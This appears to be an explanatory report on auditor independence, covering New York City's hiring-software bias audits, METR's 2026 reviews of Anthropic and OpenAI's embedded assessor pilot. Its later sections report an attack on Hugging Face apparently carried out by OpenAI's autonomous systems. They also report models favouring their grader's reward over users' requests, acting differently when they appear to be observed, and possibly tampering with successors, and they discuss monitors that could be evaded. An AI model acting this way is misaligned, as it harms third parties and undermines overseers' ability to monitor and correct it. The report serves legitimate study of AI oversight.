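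Much like the pool in the Gujarat experiment, charitable funding frees auditors from needing money from the company they audit. But it makes them depend on donors. A foundation that thinks AI is very dangerous might be more likely to renew a grant after an alarming report, and a donor with shares in an AI company might prefer a reassuring one. Koivula and Tlaie also consider philanthropy too unpredictable and small to support a lasting system.

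An auditor with charitable funding still needs the developer's permission to examine its systems, so it still fears losing access. AI developers take part in outside evaluations voluntarily, as Brundage and colleagues point out, so they can shop for auditors by choosing whom to give access. In Gujarat, by contrast, a plant that failed to submit an audit could lose its water and electricity, but about 30 percent of the plants in the study still didn't submit one in a given year.

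## New York City's mandatory bias audits of hiring software

In principle, employers in New York City can't use software that helps them choose staff (an "automated employment decision tool") unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The City of New York's *Local Law 144* (2021) set this requirement, and the city has enforced it since July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), the city was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

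### What the law requires

The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), issued by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, specifies which software the law covers. The software must use machine learning or a similar technique to produce a simple output about a candidate, such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation to interview. The law applies only if the employer relies on that output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those reached by people. A program that only transcribes interviews is not covered.

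Employers and employment agencies must have the software audited, even though most lease it from a vendor. Wright and colleagues explain that the city can regulate employers within its boundaries but not software companies based elsewhere. The vendor may still arrange much of the audit. In one of the department's examples, an employer asks its vendor for an audit, and the vendor sends the auditor data from several employers.

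Before using the tool, the employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website. The summary gives the date, the source of the data, the results for each group and the number of people left out because their sex or race was unknown. The employer must also tell applicants about the tool at least ten business days in advance. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

The law sets no standard for the tool to meet. An employer can publish a poor result and keep using the software, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

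### Rules about people and money

The department defines an independent auditor as "a person or group that is capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment" on everything the audit covers. It then lists ties that disqualify an auditor:

- involvement, now or in the past, in using, developing or distributing the tool
- an employment relationship, at any point during the audit, with an employer or agency that uses or wants to use the tool, or with its vendor
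- a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in any of those organisations during the audit

These rules all concern people and money. They don't require independence of code or position, so an auditor can run the vendor's own reporting software on data that the vendor selected. The financial rules also let the employer or vendor choose and pay the auditor, the arrangement that produced many false readings in Gujarat, and let the auditor take a job with the vendor the day after the audit ends.

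The auditor can also sell the client other services. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 17 auditors and other specialists about the law. Several also offered advice on data management or AI ethics, and two said this work paid better than the audits. Some interviewees thought an auditor could advise a client and remain independent, and that advising even improved the audit, while others refused to do both. In some early audits, a separate department of the employer acted as the auditor, on the theory that it was independent. The ban on employment ties seems to rule this out.

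The European Union's Digital Services Act limits auditors more strictly than New York's law does. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) notes that since 2024 the act has required yearly independent audits of online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users. Under Article 37, the auditor can't have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to sell any for 12 months afterwards. It can audit the same company for no more than ten years in a row, and its fee can't depend on the result. The company must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises, whereas New York's law doesn't specify how much access an auditor gets. Because the company still pays the auditor, the European rules reduce the auditor's financial dependence but don't end it.

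### The impact ratio

New York's audit consists mainly of one calculation. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor works out each group's selection rate, meaning the share of its members who move forward. The auditor then divides that rate by the rate of the most selected group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 50 and 40 percent, so the impact ratio is 1 for men and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for women. American federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring method disadvantages a group, a rule of thumb known as the "four-fifths rule". Local Law 144 doesn't mention this threshold, but auditors told Groves and colleagues that their clients cared about it.

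When a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample. In the department's example of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", 54.3 percent of men and 44.7 percent of women score above the median, which gives women a ratio of 0.82.

Auditors must repeat the calculation for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of sex with race or ethnicity, where the gaps can be much larger. In the same example, only 25 percent of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75 percent of Hispanic men, so their ratio is 0.33. But the sample includes only 12 Asian women, and one more score above the median among them would raise the ratio to 0.44. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. Wright and colleagues found that published reports omitted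 a fifth of the ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

The median can also hide discrimination, because employers rarely interview exactly the top half of their applicants. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median. The required audit would report a ratio of 1, meaning equal rates. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, the interview rate for women is 5/15 of the rate for men, a ratio of 0.33.

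A short script could do all of this arithmetic, and it would be unlikely to share a fault with the hiring software. Even so, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing the Audits* that 54 percent of published audits contained a ratio above 1, which is impossible under the department's definition. Auditors had evidently disagreed about which group to use for comparison. The larger problem is that the script can only analyse the data it receives.

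### Data from the audited party

Audits normally use records of how the tool has treated real applicants. These come from the employer, the vendor or both. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that vendors often resisted handing over records, and that non-disclosure agreements between vendors and employers made the records harder to obtain. Some clients shared little at first and gave full access only after early results suggested a problem.

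The rules leave a lot of room to choose which data an audit covers. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that an audit can leave out certain periods as long as the public summary discloses this. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The auditor said they would never do this, but an employer or vendor could do it before sending the file. Even an auditor with no ties to either company would then produce misleading results, despite calculating them correctly.

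Pooling data can have the same effect even if no one hides a row. An employer may rely on an audit that combines its records with those of other employers using the same tool. Suppose the tool advances 50 of the employer's 100 male applicants and 25 of its 100 female applicants, a ratio of 0.5. Other employers contribute 900 men and 900 women, and the tool advances half of each. The pooled rates are 50 percent for men and 47.5 percent for women, so the employer can publish a ratio of 0.95. Pooling is useful when each employer has too few applicants for a reliable result, but Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an employer's own data an audit contained.

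Researchers collected 44 reports, containing 116 audits, published between July 2023 and early November 2024. Some employers' reports on tools from the vendor HireVue contained many identical figures. DCI Consulting Group had done all the audits with unexplained duplicates. Pooling data across employers might explain the duplicates, but readers had no way to check.

When there aren't enough real records, the law allows auditors to use test data. About 16 percent of the reports used it. In some of these audits, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Random scores will usually produce similar results for every group, however biased the real tool is, so such an audit provides almost no information about the tool.

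Missing information about applicants was much more common. In 83 percent of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and the required calculation excludes those applicants. In several audits, the excluded applicants far outnumbered those included.

To see how much this can matter, return to the 100 men and 100 women, with 50 men and 40 women selected, and add 50 applicants of unknown sex. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, the selection rate for women would be 40/150, or about 27 percent, and their ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.53. If all 50 were women whom the tool selected, their rate would be 90/150, or 60 percent, and women would do better than men. In general, if a group has *n* known applicants, *s* of whom the tool selected, and *x* applicants are unknown, its true selection rate lies between:

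s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

Using these limits, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70 percent of the impact ratios they could test might really be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they divided those applicants among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28 percent. These figures show how much an audit can depend on records the employer never collected, but they do not show that the tools discriminated.

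Some clients told one auditor that their software couldn't be biased because they held no data on sex or ethnicity. Another client had no data on gender and assumed that half its applicants were men and half women, roughly as in the American population. No independence rule would have prevented these problems, because the false information came from the clients.

### Employers decide whether the law applies

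An employer also decides for itself whether the law covers its software. An employer that gives a software score 51 percent of the weight in a decision and an interview 49 percent needs an audit, but one that uses the same software and weights the two equally doesn't, unless it also uses the score to overrule other conclusions. Before the department finalized the rule, civil society groups warned that employers would use this part of the definition to exempt themselves, while industry groups asked to keep it.

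In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices to applicants, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Most of the employers had hired graduates of Cornell University, so the sample leans towards professional jobs.

| | Employers searched | Published an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
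| Without jobs open there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Wright and colleagues explain that nobody can know how many of the employers without a posted audit, about 95 percent of those with open jobs, were breaking the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such software, might have decided that its software doesn't count, or might have chosen not to publish its audit. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that the public can't distinguish an employer that breaks the law from one the law doesn't cover. Of the 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it had stopped using these tools for jobs in the city, which may be an effect of the law.

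Employers have a reason to hide a bad audit, because publishing it could help bring a federal discrimination case that costs them much more than the fine for breaking the law, which Wright and colleagues put at a maximum of $547,500 a year. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. If ten employers commission honest audits and the four with bad results keep them private, the public will see only the six good results, even though every audit was accurate.

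The published results fit this explanation but don't prove it. Of the 386 impact ratios Wright and colleagues found, only nine were below 0.8, although auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violated the four-fifths rule. But in Gerchick's larger, later collection, 53 percent of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios. Some employers do publish unfavourable results, but nobody knows how many withhold them.

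### The Comptroller's audit of the city

The office of New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. In its December 2025 audit, the office called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

Timko and Schmidt describe the findings in more detail in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI, which sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. The city relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law but received very few. When the Comptroller's staff tested the telephone line, most of their calls never reached the right department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

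The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found little wrong. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and identified 17 potential violations involving the auditor's independence, the data, the quality of the audit or its publication. All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits, so neither review could have caught employers that published nothing.

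The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It agreed to improve its handling of complaints, check that employers renew their audits each year, and get more technical help with reviewing the audits. But it declined to investigate why complaints were so rare, to look for violations that no one had reported, or to pursue all the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

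Since then, the city has passed *Local Law 25 of 2026*, which orders a study and a public report on how algorithmic tools affect employees. Cunningham and Witt (2026) report that Illinois's human rights law has expressly prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026, whereas Local Law 144 only requires employers to publish their audit figures.

Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register each audit with the regulator before using a tool, and to keep old audits available. This would stop employers from replacing an embarrassing report unnoticed, which was possible on some websites because each new audit was posted at the old one's address. Wright and colleagues would extend the law to any software that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight employers say they give the results. Neither proposal would ensure that the auditor's file is complete,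 but an auditor could compare the number of applicants in the file with the number in the employer's recruitment system.

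## METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic

An auditor in New York often sees only the data that an employer or vendor chooses to send. An auditor with deeper access can learn more, but much of it will be confidential, so the company will want a say in what the auditor publishes. METR, the nonprofit that agreed to investigate Anthropic's July incidents, had both kinds of access in 2026. It based one review on a single document, and Anthropic removed nothing from the review. For another report, METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, and Anthropic removed from the report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

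METR had checked Anthropic's claims before. Anthropic's Risk Reports have a section on automated R&D, meaning AI models doing research and development that people used to do. In May, METR (2026) reviewed this section of the February report and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about their use of Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model the section covered, and its summary counted a missing answer as a no. From the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6, which it could run because Anthropic had released the model.

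METR published two versions of that review, one assessing the section as METR first received it and the other allowing for corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. An appendix describes the differences, so readers can see what changed after the company responded. In March, METR (2026) had seen a fuller version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and judged each of five redactions. By the autumn, Anthropic had the right to redact METR's own reports.

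### A review of one document

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic claimed that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. On October 20, METR published its review of that claim, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight.

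Anthropic could remove any part of the review or veto its publication, but did neither. METR clarified some wording and improved some of its methodology after hearing Anthropic's comments, but changed none of its conclusions.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. Its main reason was that the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than that Anthropic's safeguards or training would prevent one. That reason may not hold for the next model if it is more capable. METR also called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

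The internal version of the Risk Report contained examples that Anthropic had omitted from the public version. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic left METR's review intact, but readers still can't check this criticism without the examples.

A veto can matter even if the company never uses it, because a reviewer who wants a review published has a reason to soften it before sending the draft. The harsh wording of this review suggests that METR didn't soften it much. But METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion, so the case doesn't show what Anthropic would have done with a review that called the risk high.

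### Eleven weeks of access

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies to verify that they were slowing down. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that evaluators at Anthropic would have about the same access as the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but couldn't redact a finding just because it was unfavourable.

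Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". According to a Japanese news report by Akinai (2026), the team has six people, and Anthropic gave them company hardware and office space. They are embedded assessors, meaning outside evaluators who work inside a developer's offices or systems with access to non-public material.

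By then METR had spent two months studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work ran from August 12 to October 29, took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, and included about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of AI models, mostly for data analysis, so Anthropic's models probably helped analyse Anthropic's data. This weakens METR's independence of code a little, though people can check a trend line more easily than a model's judgement of a transcript.

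According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal measurements from training, and time with researchers who could explain the figures. This was more than METR had expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither requested nor received access to the models themselves. It kept sole control of its methods and conclusions.

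METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5, 2026. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, whose results are fairly easy to grade. METR said it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

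Part of the evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast these scores rose before and after October 2025. In its main analysis, they rose 1.9 times as fast afterwards. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, most of which fitted the data about equally well, gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate was 1.4.

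Mowshowitz (2026), the blogger known as thezvi, points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, when Mythos Preview arrived, and that its rate did not otherwise change. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI models improve themselves.) Access to internal data, which included the scores of newer, unreleased models, made a lasting change in the rate look more plausible.

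METR also used the interviews and internal data to consider why progress had sped up. It confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the cause. One researcher said that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up by October. In informal Slack polls, staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. Faster work may not speed up research by as much, because a researcher who sets up ten experiments in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, and all ten may fail.

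### Had Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

On the same day, METR published a review of what Anthropic had said about this subject in August. Anthropic uses a threshold as an early warning that AI may be starting to improve itself dangerously fast. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) quotes the threshold as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". Anthropic sets the threshold itself and had updated it since the previous Risk Report.

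The public Risk Report stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had access to the private version, which expressed less certainty. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

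Both descriptions of 1.97 are accurate, but a reader who sees only "less than two" might imagine 1.3. An auditor with only the public version couldn't have known how close the estimate was to two.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. After reading the report on research speed, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had crossed that threshold.

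Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold depends partly on whether the whole speedup counts or only the part caused by AI. If progress has doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old rate, which is below the threshold if only AI's part counts. With the same share, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 becomes 1.24 to 2.6. These figures are for October, so they don't show whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold in July, but they help explain why METR said only that this was "plausible".

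### What readers can still check

A redaction right is the audited party's contractual power to remove material from an auditor's published report. For both November reports, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. As worded, this covers more than the grounds for redaction Amodei had listed in September.

In return, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing information. Without the first disclosure, readers could mistake a redacted report for a complete one. The second helps because readers may not be able to tell whether a company has removed a minor detail or the main support for a conclusion.

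METR used this right in its assessment of research speed. It told readers that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. A table in the report lists important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss. Together, the table and notes in the text cover every redaction that was important to METR's conclusions, though METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

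The table below takes three of METR's findings and shows what an outsider can check, drawing also on the accounts by Brinsa and Mowshowitz.

| Finding | What readers can examine | What they have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 | The estimate, its range and the effect of other assumptions | Scores of unreleased models, which outsiders can't test |
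| AI caused about 80 percent of the speed-up | Staff remarks, poll results and METR's stated uncertainty | Some of the evidence METR used to weigh other explanations |
| METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further | The conclusion | The analysis of bottlenecks, which Anthropic redacted |

Readers can check the most about how fast Anthropic's models have improved so far and the least about whether progress will keep accelerating. That second question matters more for future risk. For example, a shortage of computing power might stop the acceleration even if AI wrote all the code. METR considered possible bottlenecks of this general kind, but outsiders can't follow its reasoning.

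METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty, and METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on that judgement "much more than would be ideal".

### Where the reviews fall on the assurance scale

Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers could tell how much confidence an audit deserves. (Three of the paper's authors work at METR.) The levels differ in how much the auditor takes on trust and how much of the company it examines:

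- AAL-1 was the best existing practice in January 2026. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mainly judges a particular system.
- AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at risks across the company.
- AAL-3 goes further in the same direction, with the auditor taking fewer assumptions for granted and examining the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks.
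- AAL-4 is the only level at which the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company.

They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

The October review reaches AAL-1 at most. It covered risks across the company, including those from models that only staff used, so it was broader than a test of one system. But METR took nearly all its information from a document that Anthropic had written to defend its own conclusion.

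METR's assessment of research speed comes closer to AAL-2. METR had internal data and interviews, so it could compare managers' claims with the figures and with researchers' accounts. But the assessment covered one question rather than the company's risks as a whole, and METR didn't test the unreleased models. In its November review of the Risk Report, METR used the same access to check a specific claim and found the public wording less informative than it should have been. That review reaches about AAL-2 for the claim, but it doesn't assess the company as a whole either.

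None of the reports reaches the top two levels. Anthropic kept the records and could decline requests, so METR would have found it hard to detect a set of results that nobody mentioned. Anthropic itself had overlooked a set of transcripts that summer.

Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as systems change. METR's review of the R&D section appeared almost four months after the date of the models it covered, while its assessment of research speed appeared a week after its access ended. If Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before, audits of them also go out of date about twice as fast.

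The levels describe how much an auditor can establish, not how much it can show to others. An auditor could in principle complete an AAL-4 audit and publish only one sentence about it. Anthropic's redactions didn't reduce what METR knew, but they left readers with less reason to be confident than METR had.

### Trading evidence for access

Anthropic generally justifies redaction by arguing that some safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of its computing power or training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public. Three weeks after Anthropic published that phrase, METR's readers received the conclusions but not most of the best evidence.

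Anthropic said the November redactions were meant to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

There is a reasonable safety argument for redacting evidence of research speed. If METR had found that automating one step of training saved Anthropic a month, publishing this would support METR's conclusion but also show competitors which step to automate. However, the redaction would also protect Anthropic's lead, and an outsider can't tell which motive decided a particular case. The conflict is especially sharp for research speed because evidence of how fast a company works often reveals its methods. By contrast,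 an auditor can probably describe a weak monitor without helping competitors build better models, though the description might help someone evade the monitor.

Six weeks earlier, Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity, had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* for publishing as much evidence as possible. She thinks the science of losing control of AI is too young for evaluators to issue verdicts, and that companies make few claims precise enough to verify. She therefore wants evaluators to produce evidence that others can interpret. Outside scientists would still have to trust that METR wasn't lying, but as far as possible they shouldn't have to trust its judgement on hard scientific questions.

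Cotra gives three reasons. Companies learn about one another's safety practices mainly from what is public. Outside scientists can contribute only if they know enough, and they gain less from moving fast than company staff do. Published evidence also lets people judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one. She accepts that some redaction is unavoidable, but cites METR's August report on a security incident involving OpenAI as an example of what can be published. She says a careful reader would interpret that report about as well as she does. Readers of the November assessment are much less well placed to interpret it.

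Krywko's article also quotes outside critics of Amodei's proposal. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argued that a company which reserves a right to redact in its first proposal has already lost on safety. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expected redactions to depend on politics and commerce. The November reports partly support these criticisms, since Anthropic gave a competitive reason for removing so much. Despite the redactions, METR still published its view that Anthropic might have crossed its own threshold.

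Both critics also worried about assessors working beside the people they assess. Chiodo described auditors who get a badge and a desk, enjoy the Friday drinks, and find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The National Research Council saw a similar danger in checking teams that sit within a development group. METR's November findings show little sign of this, but eleven weeks is a short time, and friendships and habits may have more effect over several years.

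Yet Chiodo also thinks that auditors need people more than documents, and that an auditor given only a million documents will get nothing done. METR's interviews support his view, since they produced competing explanations that METR couldn't have got from a table of benchmark scores. Auditors could get some of this benefit by visiting regularly, without having permanent desks.

Models may also behave differently when assessors test them from inside a company. Krywko reports that Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks while varying who the models appeared to be working for. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. METR's study of research speed avoided this problem because it didn't test the models. An embedded assessor who tests a model through an employee's account might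 see better behaviour than the public does.

Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if they were necessary to get the report. That seems right for November. Without METR's access, the public would have had only Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" and could not have known that the private estimate was so close. The arrangement would be much worse if METR couldn't disclose that there were redactions, because readers would then assume the benchmark trend was METR's whole case.

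More people could see the evidence without Anthropic publishing it. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving unredacted reports to company boards and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a shorter version. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A second evaluator could also read the full report under the same confidentiality terms and publish its own view of the redactions, as METR did with Anthropic's sabotage report in March. Because so much of the evidence is ambiguous, it would be useful to know whether a second team interprets it the same way.

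## OpenAI's embedded assessors and the AEF-1 standard

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched Anthropic's September proposal for outside evaluators. On September 12, 2026, he pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI's pilot, announced in November, gives four outside organisations less access than that. Apollo Research and Transluce published their terms before they had any findings, so readers can judge the arrangement before they know whether the results favour OpenAI.

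### From the pledge to the pilot

Altman made his pledge after details emerged of an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own autonomous systems carried out the attack.

Apollo Research is an independent laboratory that looks for scheming, in which an AI model covertly works against its developers. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the Hugging Face attack to argue that outsiders need access during training. Outsiders had often tested only the final checkpoint, the last saved version of a model before release, but the problem behind the attack arose much earlier. A model can also do harm inside the company long before release, for example by tampering with its successor. Other risks depend on the company's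 procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, which nobody can discover by testing the model alone.

On September 22, OpenAI agreed to let outside groups assess its models during training. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that the company had named no partner and set no terms of access. The same day, OpenAI published four areas it wanted assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

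Security researchers often give companies time to repair a flaw before publishing it, because publishing it sooner helps attackers. In an audit, this delay could also hide how well the company was doing before the auditor arrived. If OpenAI repairs a broken monitor in those weeks, readers still need to know that it was broken. METR dealt with a similar problem at Anthropic by publishing two versions of its May review.

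OpenAI announced the pilot on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. It presented the pilot as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds it plausible that the pilot satisfies the accord, but argues that it does not meet the pledge, which he considers a much stronger commitment. He is glad the pilot exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to run it, and he calls the assessors credible.

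### What each assessor examines

| Assessor | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers | Two reports, after redaction |
| Goodfire | Study models' internal workings to monitor and debug training | The numbers inside the models | Findings as the work progresses |
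| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after redaction |
| Transluce | Judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts | One report on released models, after redaction |

Apollo planned to send six people to OpenAI for four months, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes. They were to test four claims:

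1. Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control.
2. Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. If a monitor detects only one attempt in five, it would miss all of five unrelated attempts about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A record with no attempts is therefore reassuring only if Apollo can also show that the monitor works.

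Apollo and OpenAI have worked together before. They stress-tested training that OpenAI had designed to prevent scheming. They also found that as reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for success at tasks) continues, models can increasingly favour what their grader will reward over what users ask for. That finding was unfavourable to OpenAI, and the experience should help Apollo know what to check. But Apollo may now have to judge methods it helped to test, which is close to the self-review threat in accountants' ethics codes.

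METR's assessment covers one training run, which OpenAI selected. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities, designs its own searches and experiments, and can look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. This freedom matters because Anthropic's audit before releasing Mythos 5 missed a dangerous situation that nobody had thought to test. However, METR sees only samples of the run's records, which may not include a rare failure. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, in which METR would test OpenAI's monitors, as it did once recently.

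Goodfire's work is the least like an audit. The company specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. An audit needs at least one intended user besides the audited party, but the public gets only what Goodfire decides to publish. The work could still make OpenAI's models safer, perhaps more than a critical report would, but it isn't an outside opinion on OpenAI.

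Transluce's assignment, six weeks from early December, is the shortest with a stated length. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will review the tests OpenAI uses after training to detect deception, manipulation and cheating. They can read models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and run some of their own tests on the available models. Running its own tests makes Transluce less dependent on OpenAI's code, and so more likely to find misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests overlook.

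### Payment, staff and publication

Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, which removes the fee as a source of pressure. But OpenAI controls other things that Transluce needs. It provides computing power, devices and desks, which Transluce would otherwise have to supply itself.

OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. A developer has good reason to check people who will work in its offices, but it could also use this power to reject a harsh critic by calling the criticism a conflict of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions.

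OpenAI also receives the report in advance and can request redaction of intellectual property and other non-public information. Apollo's agreement allows OpenAI to request redactions of confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but OpenAI cannot request them just because a finding is unfavourable. Both assessors can tell readers if redactions affected their conclusions. These terms resemble the ones METR had at Anthropic.

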